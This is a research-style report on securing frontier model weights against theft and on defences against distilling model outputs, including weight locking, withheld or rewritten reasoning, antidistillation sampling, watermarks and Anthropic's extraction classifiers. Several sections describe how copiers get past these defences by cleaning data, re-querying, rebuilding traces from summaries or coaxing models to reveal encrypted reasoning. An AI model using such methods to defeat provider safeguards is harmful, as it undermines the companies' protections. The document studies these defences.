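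Leading models have grown since those leaks, and a thief needs a lot of hardware to run one. Nathan Lambert estimated how much in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. He was considering a model like Mythos whose weights had been published, but a thief would need the same hardware.

Lambert guessed that running a model with 8 trillion weights would require on the order of 100 H100 chips, cost about $10,000 a day, and might still be slow. He warned readers not to take his figures as ground truth, but his chip count is consistent with the memory needed to store the weights. A hundred chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold 8 terabytes, the size of 8 trillion weights at one byte each. That leaves no memory for the text the model is working on, so a thief would need somewhat more chips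 or would have to compress the weights. At two bytes per weight, the number of chips doubles.

A hundred chips running all day use 2,400 chip-hours, so they would need three years to use as many as DeepSeek reports for pretraining V3. The cost per answer depends on how busy the chips are. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, $10,000 buys two billion tokens, so Lambert's cluster would have to produce that many every day, or about 23,000 per second, to be as cheap. A company with millions of customers can keep its chips that busy, but a thief with a few dozen users could not and would pay far more per token.

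Nevo called the compute needed to run a stolen model negligible, while Lambert called running leading models very expensive. They were making different comparisons. A year on Lambert's cluster costs about $3.7 million, which is small next to the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4 but far more than most individuals can afford.

The thief would also need software for the model to use. Lambert stressed that current models depend on complex tools, such as Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, and that the tools for Mythos very likely included innovations. A thief could connect the model to other tools, but it might work less well with tools it wasn't trained with. Nevo thought that working out the architecture and getting the model running were minor tasks compared with producing the weights.

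### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Nevo said that whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation appears depends on what the thief wants it for. A country or company competing to have the most capable model cares about being overtaken, but someone who wants to cause serious harm with the model may not, because the stolen copy can still do the same damage after a better one comes out.

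The longer the competitor waits to use the stolen model, the less compute the theft saves, because the alternative takes less and less compute. Lambert estimated that open-weight models reproduce a leading developer's capabilities after 6 to 18 months. After that, the competitor could download a similar model for free. Running the stolen model on Lambert's cluster for 6 to 18 months would cost between $1.8 million and $5.5 million.

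Nevo nevertheless thought that a theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. A lead of years seems too long for a Chinese developer, since Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail by seven months on average. It's more plausible for a country with no leading developer, although even there free models would close much of the gap. Lambert expects open-weight models to fall further behind in overall ability, which would make a stolen model useful for longer. A thief who can train models could also use the stolen one as a starting point or a teacher, so some of the benefit would carry over into the next model.

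### Five levels of security

RAND divided attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation, then defined a security level for each. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including staff at leading AI companies and national security officials. The budget and staffing figures in the table come from the interview with Nevo.

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget for one attack |
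| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One more capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Dozens of people, or one employee with access | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hundreds of people | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people | Perhaps $1 billion |

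Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND defines a system at levels one to four as one that can "likely" stop the matching attackers, but a system at level five only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. RAND considered level five unachievable in 2024, and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

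Comparing these budgets with training costs also suggests when theft is cheaper. A $10 million operation to steal a model that cost $78 million to train is worth attempting on cost alone if its chance of success is better than about one in eight. The same operation would cost more than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reports for training V3. A billion-dollar operation would make financial sense only if the model cost more than that to develop, but a state may have non-financial reasons to steal it.

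RAND's experts mostly agreed on the first two security levels but disagreed increasingly about the higher ones. Some thought level three was enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top class of attackers. Nevo thought past attacks clearly refuted a claim similar to the first view, that standard industry practice protects against even the most capable states. He thought the pessimists slightly overstated their case, since states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

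### The ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. Reuters couldn't independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta (2026), summarizing the Financial Times article in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both companies below level three.

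According to the Greek news site Protothema, the rating means that the companies can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. That fits a company at level three, which is meant to stop attacks by criminal groups and the company's own employees. A company slightly below level three may be vulnerable to those attacks too.

Anthropic responded that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and called protecting the most powerful models a national security matter that requires government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the responses Protothema reported. Such a rating also involves a lot of judgment. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor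 a compliance regime, and a company could have some measures from level four while lacking others from level three.

### Access, outgoing data and encryption

Nevo used a simple calculation to explain why companies should limit the number of people who can read the weights. Suppose 50 employees have access, and the company is 98 percent sure of each one. The chance that none of them leaks the file is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. With ten employees, it would be 82 percent. (This treats each person's decision as independent, and the 98 percent is his illustration, not a measurement.)

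Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Part of the solution may be to let researchers work with a model through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. Most researchers need to run or fine-tune the model, but few need to read every weight.

A second kind of protection limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. An 8-terabyte file takes about 18 hours to send at one gigabit per second, but two years at one megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second. Because the weights are so much larger than the answers, some of RAND's experts thought a limit would hardly affect legitimate use. Others thought it would severely harm legitimate use and wouldn't work anyway. A large company's total text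 output can easily exceed the size of the model, so the company would have to set a separate limit for each group of machines.

Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the hardware, and releases the key only after checking that the hardware is running approved software. A thief who copied the encrypted file without the key would save no compute. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a promising next step, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use with large models.

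RAND places confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing data at level four. It also asks for four independent layers of security at that level, compared with two at level three and eight at level five. If each layer independently stopped nine attacks in ten, two layers would let through one attack in 100, and four would let through one in 10,000. Real layers aren't fully independent, since an attacker who knows of many undisclosed software flaws may be able to defeat several layers.

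Protothema notes that tighter access controls and restrictions on research data could also slow development while companies are competing. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

### Weights that are hard to fine-tune

A company could also try to make its weights less useful to anyone who obtains them. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, a 2026 study done at Apple by Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, describes a way to change a model so that it takes more computation to fine-tune but remains usable. The method was designed for open-weight models, but it would also protect a stolen copy if the owner had applied it before the theft.

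Simple locks don't work against someone who can read the weights. For example, an owner could divide all the weights in one layer by 1,000 and multiply those in the next by 1,000. In some networks this leaves every answer unchanged but makes training unstable. An attacker can see the imbalance in the weights' sizes and undo it. Sakamoto and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how their lock works, so they needed one that is hard to undo even with that knowledge.

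The method relies on a difference between running a network and training it. A network that is only answering questions can discard its intermediate results along the way. Training works backward through every step, so it must either store those results or recompute them. This makes a network with many steps much harder to train than to run.

Each layer of a language model contains a wide block that processes every token separately. Sakamoto and colleagues replace this block with a long chain of thin layers:

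h₀ = z

h_{i+1} = h_i + α_i U_i σ(V_i norm(h_i))

Here z is the list of d numbers that enters the block, and the last h is its output. V_i compresses the list to r numbers, σ applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and U_i expands them back to d. The function norm rescales the list, and α_i is a single learned number. Each thin layer has about 2dr weights, so a smaller r allows more layers with the same number of weights. When r is 32, a chain of 141 layers has about as many weights as one original block in Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B.

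The owner makes the chains by distillation. It first trains each chain to reproduce the output of the block it replaces, then trains all of them together to make the whole model's probabilities match the original's. The locked model isn't quite as good as the original. For example, Qwen3-0.6B's MMLU score fell from 40.3 to 36.8 percent. Models that the researchers pretrained themselves and locked using the same text lost less. The locked model is also slower to run. In tests on a model with 8 billion weights, the longest chains made reading a text 1.22 to 2.35 times slower, depending on the text's length.

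### How much the lock costs a thief

Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text. The original needed 4.8 times fewer tokens to match the best result of the locked model, and then went on to a better result that the locked model never reached. The locked model also has to recompute its intermediate results, which raises the cost of training from 6 to 8 FLOP per weight and token. Together that makes

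4.8 × 8/6 = 6.4 times as much compute.

The difference in chip time was a factor of 109, but the researchers consider this an overestimate because it includes a slowdown in running the model that better software mostly removes.

Even with the lock, a short fine-tuning run would take little compute compared with pretraining. Fine-tuning a model of V3's size on a billion tokens takes 180 chip-hours without the lock. It would take 1,150 at 6.4 times the compute and about 20,000 at 109 times, which is still less than 1 percent of V3's pretraining. The lock would matter more to a thief who planned training on the scale of R1's. Multiplying the 147,000 chip-hours behind R1 by 6.4 gives about 940,000, or 35 percent of V3's pretraining. That estimate is probably too high, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which the lock hardly slows. Nobody has tested the lock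 on a model anywhere near this size.

The effect also depends on the task. On source code, the locked models ended up about as good as the originals. When trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones, both versions reached 90 percent accuracy in nearly the same number of steps, but each step took the locked model much longer.

Long chains make each training step slower and use more memory, but they don't explain why fine-tuning a locked model takes extra tokens. In one of the study's tests, Sakamoto and colleagues locked a model with 1.7 billion weights using chains of different lengths, from 142 layers down to one. All of them resisted fine-tuning equally well, as measured by the number of tokens needed. The researchers attribute the extra tokens to the mismatch between the new blocks and the ones they replaced.

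A thief could also try to remove the lock. In the recovery experiment, the researchers copied everything except the chains from the locked Qwen3-0.6B and replaced the chains with ordinary blocks with random weights. They trained each new block to imitate the chain it replaced, then trained the whole model to match the locked model's probabilities. They repeated this with different amounts of training in each stage. Among the runs that reached the best range of results, the one that used the least compute took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10¹⁸ it took to lock the model and about 50 times as much as the fine-tuning run on Wikipedia text.

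Sakamoto and colleagues compare this with compute-optimal pretraining, in which the developer chooses the amount of text that gives the best results for the compute. Recovery took about a fifth of the compute that such pretraining would take for a model this small. They call the figure a lower bound because the recovered model was still improving when they stopped. They had also given the attacker the text used for locking, and recovery went less well in a separate test with other web text.

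However, developers now train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal. Wani and colleagues use a figure of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining Qwen3-8B. If Alibaba trained the 0.6-billion-parameter version on as much text, its pretraining took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the recovery run used only 0.006 percent of that amount. Even the longest run in the test with other text, at 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, used only 0.02 percent. A thief who wanted to fine-tune the model for one task would have little reason to remove the lock first, but one who wanted to adapt it many times, or pass it on to others, would have to run the recovery only once.

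The lock makes only fine-tuning harder, so it doesn't stop a thief from using the model as it is. It would therefore do more to protect a base model, which needs further training, than a finished assistant. An owner who wants to continue training the model also has to keep an unlocked copy, which a thief could steal instead.

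## Experiments on making answers harder to learn from

A company can keep its weights on its own machines, but it has to send answers to its customers, any of whom could be training a student model on them. Researchers have tested whether the company can protect itself by sending less, changing the text so a student learns less from it, or hiding a mark in the text that later shows up in the student.

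Most of these tests compare a student trained on protected answers with one trained on ordinary answers. The comparison is only informative if the ordinary answers helped in the first place. Suppose a student scores S₀ without the teacher, S_u after training on unprotected answers and S_p after training on protected ones. Then

share of the gain removed = (S_u − S_p) / (S_u − S₀)

A value of 0 means the defence has no effect, and a value of 1 means the student learned nothing from the answers the copier paid for. A value above 1 means the answers made the student worse, which adds little protection because a copier who tests the student can discard those answers.

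### Withholding logits and reasoning

Most providers now withhold logits. Honest users lose little, mainly a way for their software to check how sure the model is. A provider could instead return altered logits. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes passing them through a learned matrix that reduces how much they reveal about the question beyond what the correct answer reveals. It reports that students trained on the altered logits were much weaker, with no real loss of accuracy for users. None of the studies described here measures how many more written answers a student needs to make up for missing logits.

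The provider can also return only the final answer, without the reasoning trace. This withholds the worked steps that a student model learns most from, but it also prevents users from checking those steps.

### DistillGuard's ten runs

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defences in the same setup. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its long reasoning switched off, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. The teacher answered 3,000 mathematics questions, 3,000 programming questions and 4,000 general ones. Jiang trained one copy of the student on the unchanged answers and nine others on altered versions.

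The tests were MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), HumanEval+ (164 programming tasks) and MT-Bench (80 conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10). The last column shows how accurate the teacher's own answers were after each change, calculated from Jiang's relative losses.

| What the student trained on | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Teacher on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
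| Nothing (undistilled student) | 68.4% | 94.5% | 8.04 | |
| Unchanged answers | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 78.4% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 78.4% |
| Complete paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75.4% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 68.4% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
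| Final answers only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 75.2% |

Jiang concludes that most defences of this kind barely work, since only one of the 27 scores fell far below that of the student trained on unchanged answers. But training on unchanged answers hadn't improved the student's mathematics or programming. It lowered the MATH-500 score by 0.6 points, so a defence had no gain to remove, and a student trained on paraphrased answers would score about the same whether or not paraphrasing works as a defence. Many of the remaining differences could be chance, because a score near 67 percent on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points.

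Training on the unchanged answers improved the student's score only on MT-Bench, by 0.16 points. Mixing in wrong answers removed that gain at every proportion tested, though the judge was the same model as the undistilled student and may favour its own style. A company probably wouldn't sell a service that deliberately gets 5 percent of its answers wrong, let alone 30 percent.

Training on final answers alone made the student substantially worse at mathematics, apparently because it learned to skip the intermediate steps. A copier who noticed this would go back to the undistilled model, which scored 68.4 percent.

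The teacher's 12.6 percent in the same row is strangely low. Jiang's program removed the working after the teacher had finished, so the final answers should have been about as accurate as before. Perhaps the program often extracted the wrong text, or the scoring software didn't recognize bare answers. If the program extracted the wrong text, the student also trained on wrong answers, which would explain part of its drop in accuracy. A commercial model that hides its reasoning still does the reasoning, so its users shouldn't see a loss like this.

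Jiang tested only a copier who asks each question once and trains on every answer. Jiang did not measure the effect of filtering the answers or any increase in the copier's queries or compute. All ten runs took about 150 chip-hours, so repeating them with a student that does gain from its teacher would take little compute.

### Summaries in place of traces

Companies often show a summary of the reasoning instead of removing it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues tested how much protection this gives (*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They argue that a serious copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, so researchers should judge a defence after that training.

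The researchers first tested whether learning from a teacher's answers still helps once a model has also had reinforcement learning. They gave the same reinforcement learning to students and untaught models, a small version of the matched experiment that commentators on the Chinese campaigns have called for. Training on the teacher's answers raised the final average by 0.5 to 1.3 points for three small Qwen models, 6.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.8 for Google's Gemma 2B. This fits Millidge's view that copied answers mainly prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't measure how much more compute the untaught models would have needed to catch up.

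The test of summaries used Llama-3.2-3B as the student and a Qwen model, whose full traces the researchers had, as the teacher. They trained one student on the original traces and another on approximate traces rebuilt from the summaries. The student trained on rebuilt traces did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning both students scored essentially the same on the two harder sets of mathematics problems.

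They found the same pattern with two commercial teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. To make the comparison, they obtained the hidden traces through a flaw, which they reported to the companies. When they left the summaries out of the rebuilding process, the student gained nothing, so the useful information must have come from the summaries.

A little protection remained. Some students trained on rebuilt traces did worse on GSM8K, which is easier, and after a second round of training a small gap appeared between rebuilt and original traces. The students were tiny by commercial standards, and the tests covered only mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues say the extra processing takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning, but they give no FLOP count, so we don't know how much compute it adds for the copier.

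### Antidistillation sampling

At many points in an answer, the teacher could use any of several tokens and still get the right result. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) shifts the teacher's sampling towards the tokens that would most harm a student trained on them.

The owner doesn't know what student the copier will use, so it uses a small stand-in called a proxy, with weights θ. It computes g, the direction in which a change to θ most quickly increases the proxy's error on some task, such as school mathematics. It then makes a second copy of the proxy with weights θ + εg, where ε is tiny, so this copy is slightly worse at the task. For each possible next token x, the method compares the two:

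Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, Δ is positive, and training on that token should make the proxy slightly worse too. The teacher picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(x) / τ + λΔ(x))

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher answers normally.

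Both copies of the proxy have to run for every token. In the experiments the proxy had 3 billion weights and the teacher 7 billion, so the defence added 12 billion FLOP per token to the teacher's 14 billion. With a teacher that uses 37 billion weights per token, like DeepSeek-V3, the same two copies would add 16 percent to the compute per token.

Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with simply raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its text more random. The student was Llama-3.2-3B. Raising the temperature enough to push the student below its score before distillation reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20 percent, compared with 70 percent under antidistillation sampling.

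That's much better than 20, but it's still a large loss for paying customers, because the same teacher normally scores 88.8 percent on a revised version of GSM8K, according to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026). The text is also worse. In one sample from a setting with about 70 percent accuracy, the teacher responds to a question about a painter's sales by repeating the word "fiber" and declining to help, then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests of a defence should measure whether its traces are fluent and usable, as well as whether the answers are right.

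### How antidistillation sampling held up

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GSM8K experiment with a copier who makes some effort. It used the same models and 5,231 problems, and tested the defense at five strengths that left the teacher at least 70 percent accurate. Basic cleaning of the collected text was enough to raise the student above its undistilled score at all five strengths.

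In a further test, the copier could ask again when the teacher got a problem wrong. At the three weakest settings, an average of two queries per problem brought the student almost to the level it would have reached with unprotected answers. At the stronger settings, the copier needed about as many queries as an honest user would need to get correct answers, so the defence raises honest users' bills too. With enough queries, the copier could use an optional API feature, which some providers have since removed, to recover nearly all the lost performance at every strength.

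This is the only measurement in these studies of how much a defence adds to the copier's query bill. At the earlier assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a set the size of R1's fine-tuning data would cost about $215,000 instead of $108,000, still a small expense for a large developer. The factor of two may not apply to harder tasks, because a copier can easily check the answer to a school problem but not always the result of a long programming job. Libon and colleagues treat the copier's own computing as free, so they don't measure any increase in compute.

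Javaheri and colleagues tested the defence again after reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on three sets of mathematics problems. The weak setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 10 percent of its normal value, and the medium setting reduced it by about 30 percent.

| Student | Teacher's answers | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
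| | Unprotected | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| | Weak defence | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| | Medium defence | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| | Unprotected | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| | Weak defence | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| | Medium defence | 14.0% | 21.4% |

For the Qwen student, the defence removed 23 percent of the gain at the weak setting and 53 percent at the medium one. After reinforcement learning, the differences between students trained on protected and unprotected answers disappeared, and the researchers' main conclusion is that the defence had broken. But by then even the unprotected answers added only 0.3 points, so the defence had almost no gain left to remove, which is the same problem as in DistillGuard.

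In the Llama results, by contrast, the defence removed the entire gain from the teacher. Training on unprotected answers still added 3.6 points after reinforcement learning, but both students trained on protected answers scored below the one that never had a teacher. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these two students may have had a worse teacher, and they acknowledge that the defence can sometimes be effective. The title of their study is too strong for these results. However, they trained on the protected text without the cleaning that helped so much in the test by Libon and colleagues, and nobody has yet combined the two tests.

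### Rewriting the trace

Ma and colleagues use a second model to rewrite an unmodified teacher's reasoning while keeping the final answer. They searched automatically for a rewriting instruction by having a language model propose candidates. For each candidate, they trained three small proxy students on 100 rewritten answers to see which instruction harmed the students' performance most. The most harmful instruction was to use dense, formal, technical language that a non-specialist would find unclear.

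The experiments tested the method on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The table shows student accuracy on the two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH. It includes a third group of students trained only on final answers.

| Test | Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
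| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

The largest loss is 61.3 points, for the Qwen student on GSM8K, but not all of that is protection. Javaheri and colleagues measured the same model at 49.9 percent on GSM8K before any distillation, though with different prompts and scoring. If that figure is roughly right, ordinary distillation raised the score by about 25 points, and the rest of the loss is damage that a copier could avoid by discarding the data.

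The teacher's answers seemed to improve, by about 3 points on GSM8K, 22 on MATH and 34.7 on MMLU-Pro. Ma and colleagues explain that the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, corrected mistakes. It is a much stronger model than the 7-billion-weight teacher. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so the runs that used the same model as teacher and rewriter are more relevant. In those runs, the effect on the student was smaller than the headline figure but still large, and users lost almost no accuracy. With gpt-oss-120b in both roles, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K went from 93.5 to 93.3 percent, while that of the student, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 54.5 to 19.9 percent. With the 7-billion-weight model in both roles, the student lost 27.5 points.

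Rewriting the traces would have other drawbacks. The rewriter has to read the whole trace and write another one, and the user has to wait for the second trace. If the rewriter is as large as the teacher and the new trace is as long as the old one, the compute per answer triples, from 2N to 6N FLOP per token. A language model acting as judge rated the rewritten traces 3.83 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.01 for the originals and 2.71 for antidistillation sampling. Human readers might rate the rewritten traces lower, since the text is meant to be unclear.

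It isn't obvious why the method works. When the teacher itself wrote in the same dense style, students learned almost as well as from ordinary traces, so the vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Students learned little more from rewritten traces than from bare answers, perhaps because the rewriter drops many of the intermediate steps. That would explain why DistillGuard's paraphrases, which were supposed to keep all the content, had no comparable effect. It would also mean that honest users lose those steps.

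Ma and colleagues tested two countermeasures a copier might use, paraphrasing the traces and giving more weight to their key steps. Both made the students worse. The tests weren't demanding, because the paraphrasing tool dates from 2021 and the researchers didn't follow the training with reinforcement learning. Traces rebuilt from summaries worked well once that step was added. The researchers didn't measure how many more queries or how much more compute a copier would need to make up the loss.

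Other methods are meant to disturb the user less. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites traces, for example by removing the model's remarks to itself, but aims to keep the information in them. Ma and colleagues describe its effect on student models as limited. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of each trace, partly so that the copier won't notice.

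In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) change the style of an answer only when the system classifies the request as malicious, and leave other answers as they are. They do this by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values, which avoids running a proxy. The defense works only as well as the company can recognize copiers, and a company that can recognize them could also ban them. Quietly changing the answers has one advantage over a ban, because a banned copier can open another account, while one that gets poor training data may keep paying for it.

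### Marks that survive in the student

A watermark lets the owner show that someone trained on its answers, but it doesn't stop the training. The best-known kind, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, is statistical. Before each token, a secret rule based on the previous token selects part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, and the model slightly raises those tokens' logits. The owner can later count how many tokens in a text come from the selected parts:

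z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number that come from the selected parts of the vocabulary, and γ is the share of the vocabulary selected. In 200 tokens of ordinary text with γ = 0.25, about 50 would come from the selected parts. If 80 do, z is 4.9, which would almost never happen by chance. To detect copying, the owner runs the same test on the suspected student's text, but this only works if the student has picked up the preference for the selected parts.

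Ma and colleagues marked 10 percent of the teacher's traces differently, by hiding a meaningless statement such as "x137 = 666" in them. A student trained on these traces should complete the statement when given its first half. The table shows how often 20 test questions detected such a student, and how often they wrongly flagged a model that hadn't trained on marked text.

| Method | Teacher on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | False alarms |
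| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99 to 100% |
| Kirchenbauer's statistical mark | 71.2% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 0 to 1% |
| Inserted statement, earlier method | 88.8% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0 to 2% |
| Inserted statement, Ma and colleagues | 91.0% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0 to 2% |

With only five questions, their method still exposed the first and third students at least 98 percent of the time, but it exposed Llama-3.2-3B only 55 percent of the time. The false alarm rates are uncertain because each comes from 100 trials, and even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The trials also put different questions to the same few models, so they are weak evidence of how often the test would wrongly flag an unrelated company's model.

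The mark survived filtering, paraphrasing and a method designed to remove statistical watermarks, and all three made the student less accurate. But the researchers assumed that the copier didn't know what the mark was and learned from only one teacher. If marked traces were a tenth of one teacher's answers and those answers were a tenth of the training set, only 1 percent of the examples would carry the mark. The researchers didn't test such a mixture, or whether the mark survives reinforcement learning.

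Honest users would occasionally find an odd statement in the reasoning. A copier who ignores the mark needs no extra queries or compute, and so keeps the whole compute saving. No study here measures what it would take to remove the mark and still train an equally good student.

Ma and colleagues use "fingerprints" to mean marks in the model itself that help an owner recognize its weights after someone else has fine-tuned them. Fingerprints are therefore more useful against theft than against distillation. The same is true of the geometric signature that Finlayson and colleagues found in a model's outputs, because it comes from the weights of the model's last layer, and a student has its own last layer.

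Even a reliable mark would show only that a student had trained on the teacher's text, not who collected it. The student's developer may have bought the text or found it online.

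## Defences in use by companies and governments

Companies have relied more on controlling who receives their models' text, and how much of the reasoning users can access, than on changing the text. Anthropic described its approach in a post on October 12, 2026, after a year in which it had accused several Chinese companies of copying Claude. US agencies have gone further and advised companies to alter the models' answers.

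### How Anthropic protects Claude's reasoning

Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning so that API customers can't read it. A customer's program sends the encrypted reasoning back with the rest of the conversation in each new request, and Claude can read it. An attacker who has collected encrypted reasoning may therefore try to get a model to repeat it in plain text.

Anthropic now restricts which models and accounts can use Claude's reasoning. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read reasoning from the newest ones. API accounts created since August 31 also can't change certain parts of an earlier conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only for the organization that requested it.

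Anthropic explains on its support site that if a program sends reasoning generated under an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and answers anyway. This makes it harder for a copier to move collected transcripts to a new account after a ban. It also protects ordinary customers by keeping a leaked transcript from exposing any private information in the encrypted reasoning.

Anthropic also screens requests with a two-stage classifier, a pair of models trained to recognize attempts to extract reasoning. It had built a similar system against requests for dangerous information. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company explains that an earlier single classifier, which read both sides of every conversation, had added 50 percent to the compute. In the two-stage version, a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate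 and expensive one. The first stage can therefore afford to raise many false alarms, since the second can still clear them. If the cheap stage costs 1 percent of the model's compute, the expensive one costs 50 percent, and the first passes on 5 percent of exchanges, the total is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 percent. (These three percentages are only an illustration.)

Anthropic says its distillation filter has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent and is about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build bioweapons (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a distillation campaign began. It finds them by looking for patterns across accounts, such as similar wording, payment details and timing.

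At Alibaba's average rate between May and July, a campaign would still generate about 137,000 exchanges in two hours, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. New accounts may also replace the banned ones. Just Security notes that this happened within hours in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, when one network was running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude writes anything. *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists three categories of blocked requests that are charged: attempts to extract reasoning, help with building competing AI models, and dangerous biology. Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at this stage over cyberattacks, and it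 doesn't claim that false positives are rare in that category.

A copier pays only for the text it sent in a blocked request, because there is no answer to charge for. At a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, a million blocked requests of 10,000 tokens each would cost $50,000. That is a small sum for a large company, but it does mean that trying thousands of variations to find one that gets through costs money.

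### What the reported reduction measures

Anthropic reports that copiers now extract 90 to 99 percent fewer reasoning tokens than before. The company measured this on its own platform, and nobody outside the company has checked it. The figure excludes any copying that has moved to another provider and any extraction that Anthropic failed to detect.

Undetected extraction could make the reduction look larger than it is. If Anthropic detects a share d of all extraction, then

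true reduction = measured reduction × (d after / d before)

Suppose Anthropic detected 80 percent of copying before the changes and 40 percent afterwards, because the remaining copiers were better at hiding. A measured tenfold reduction would then be only a fivefold reduction in reality. If detection improved instead, the true reduction would be larger than measured. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic acknowledges it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system. The company also doesn't know how long the protections will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

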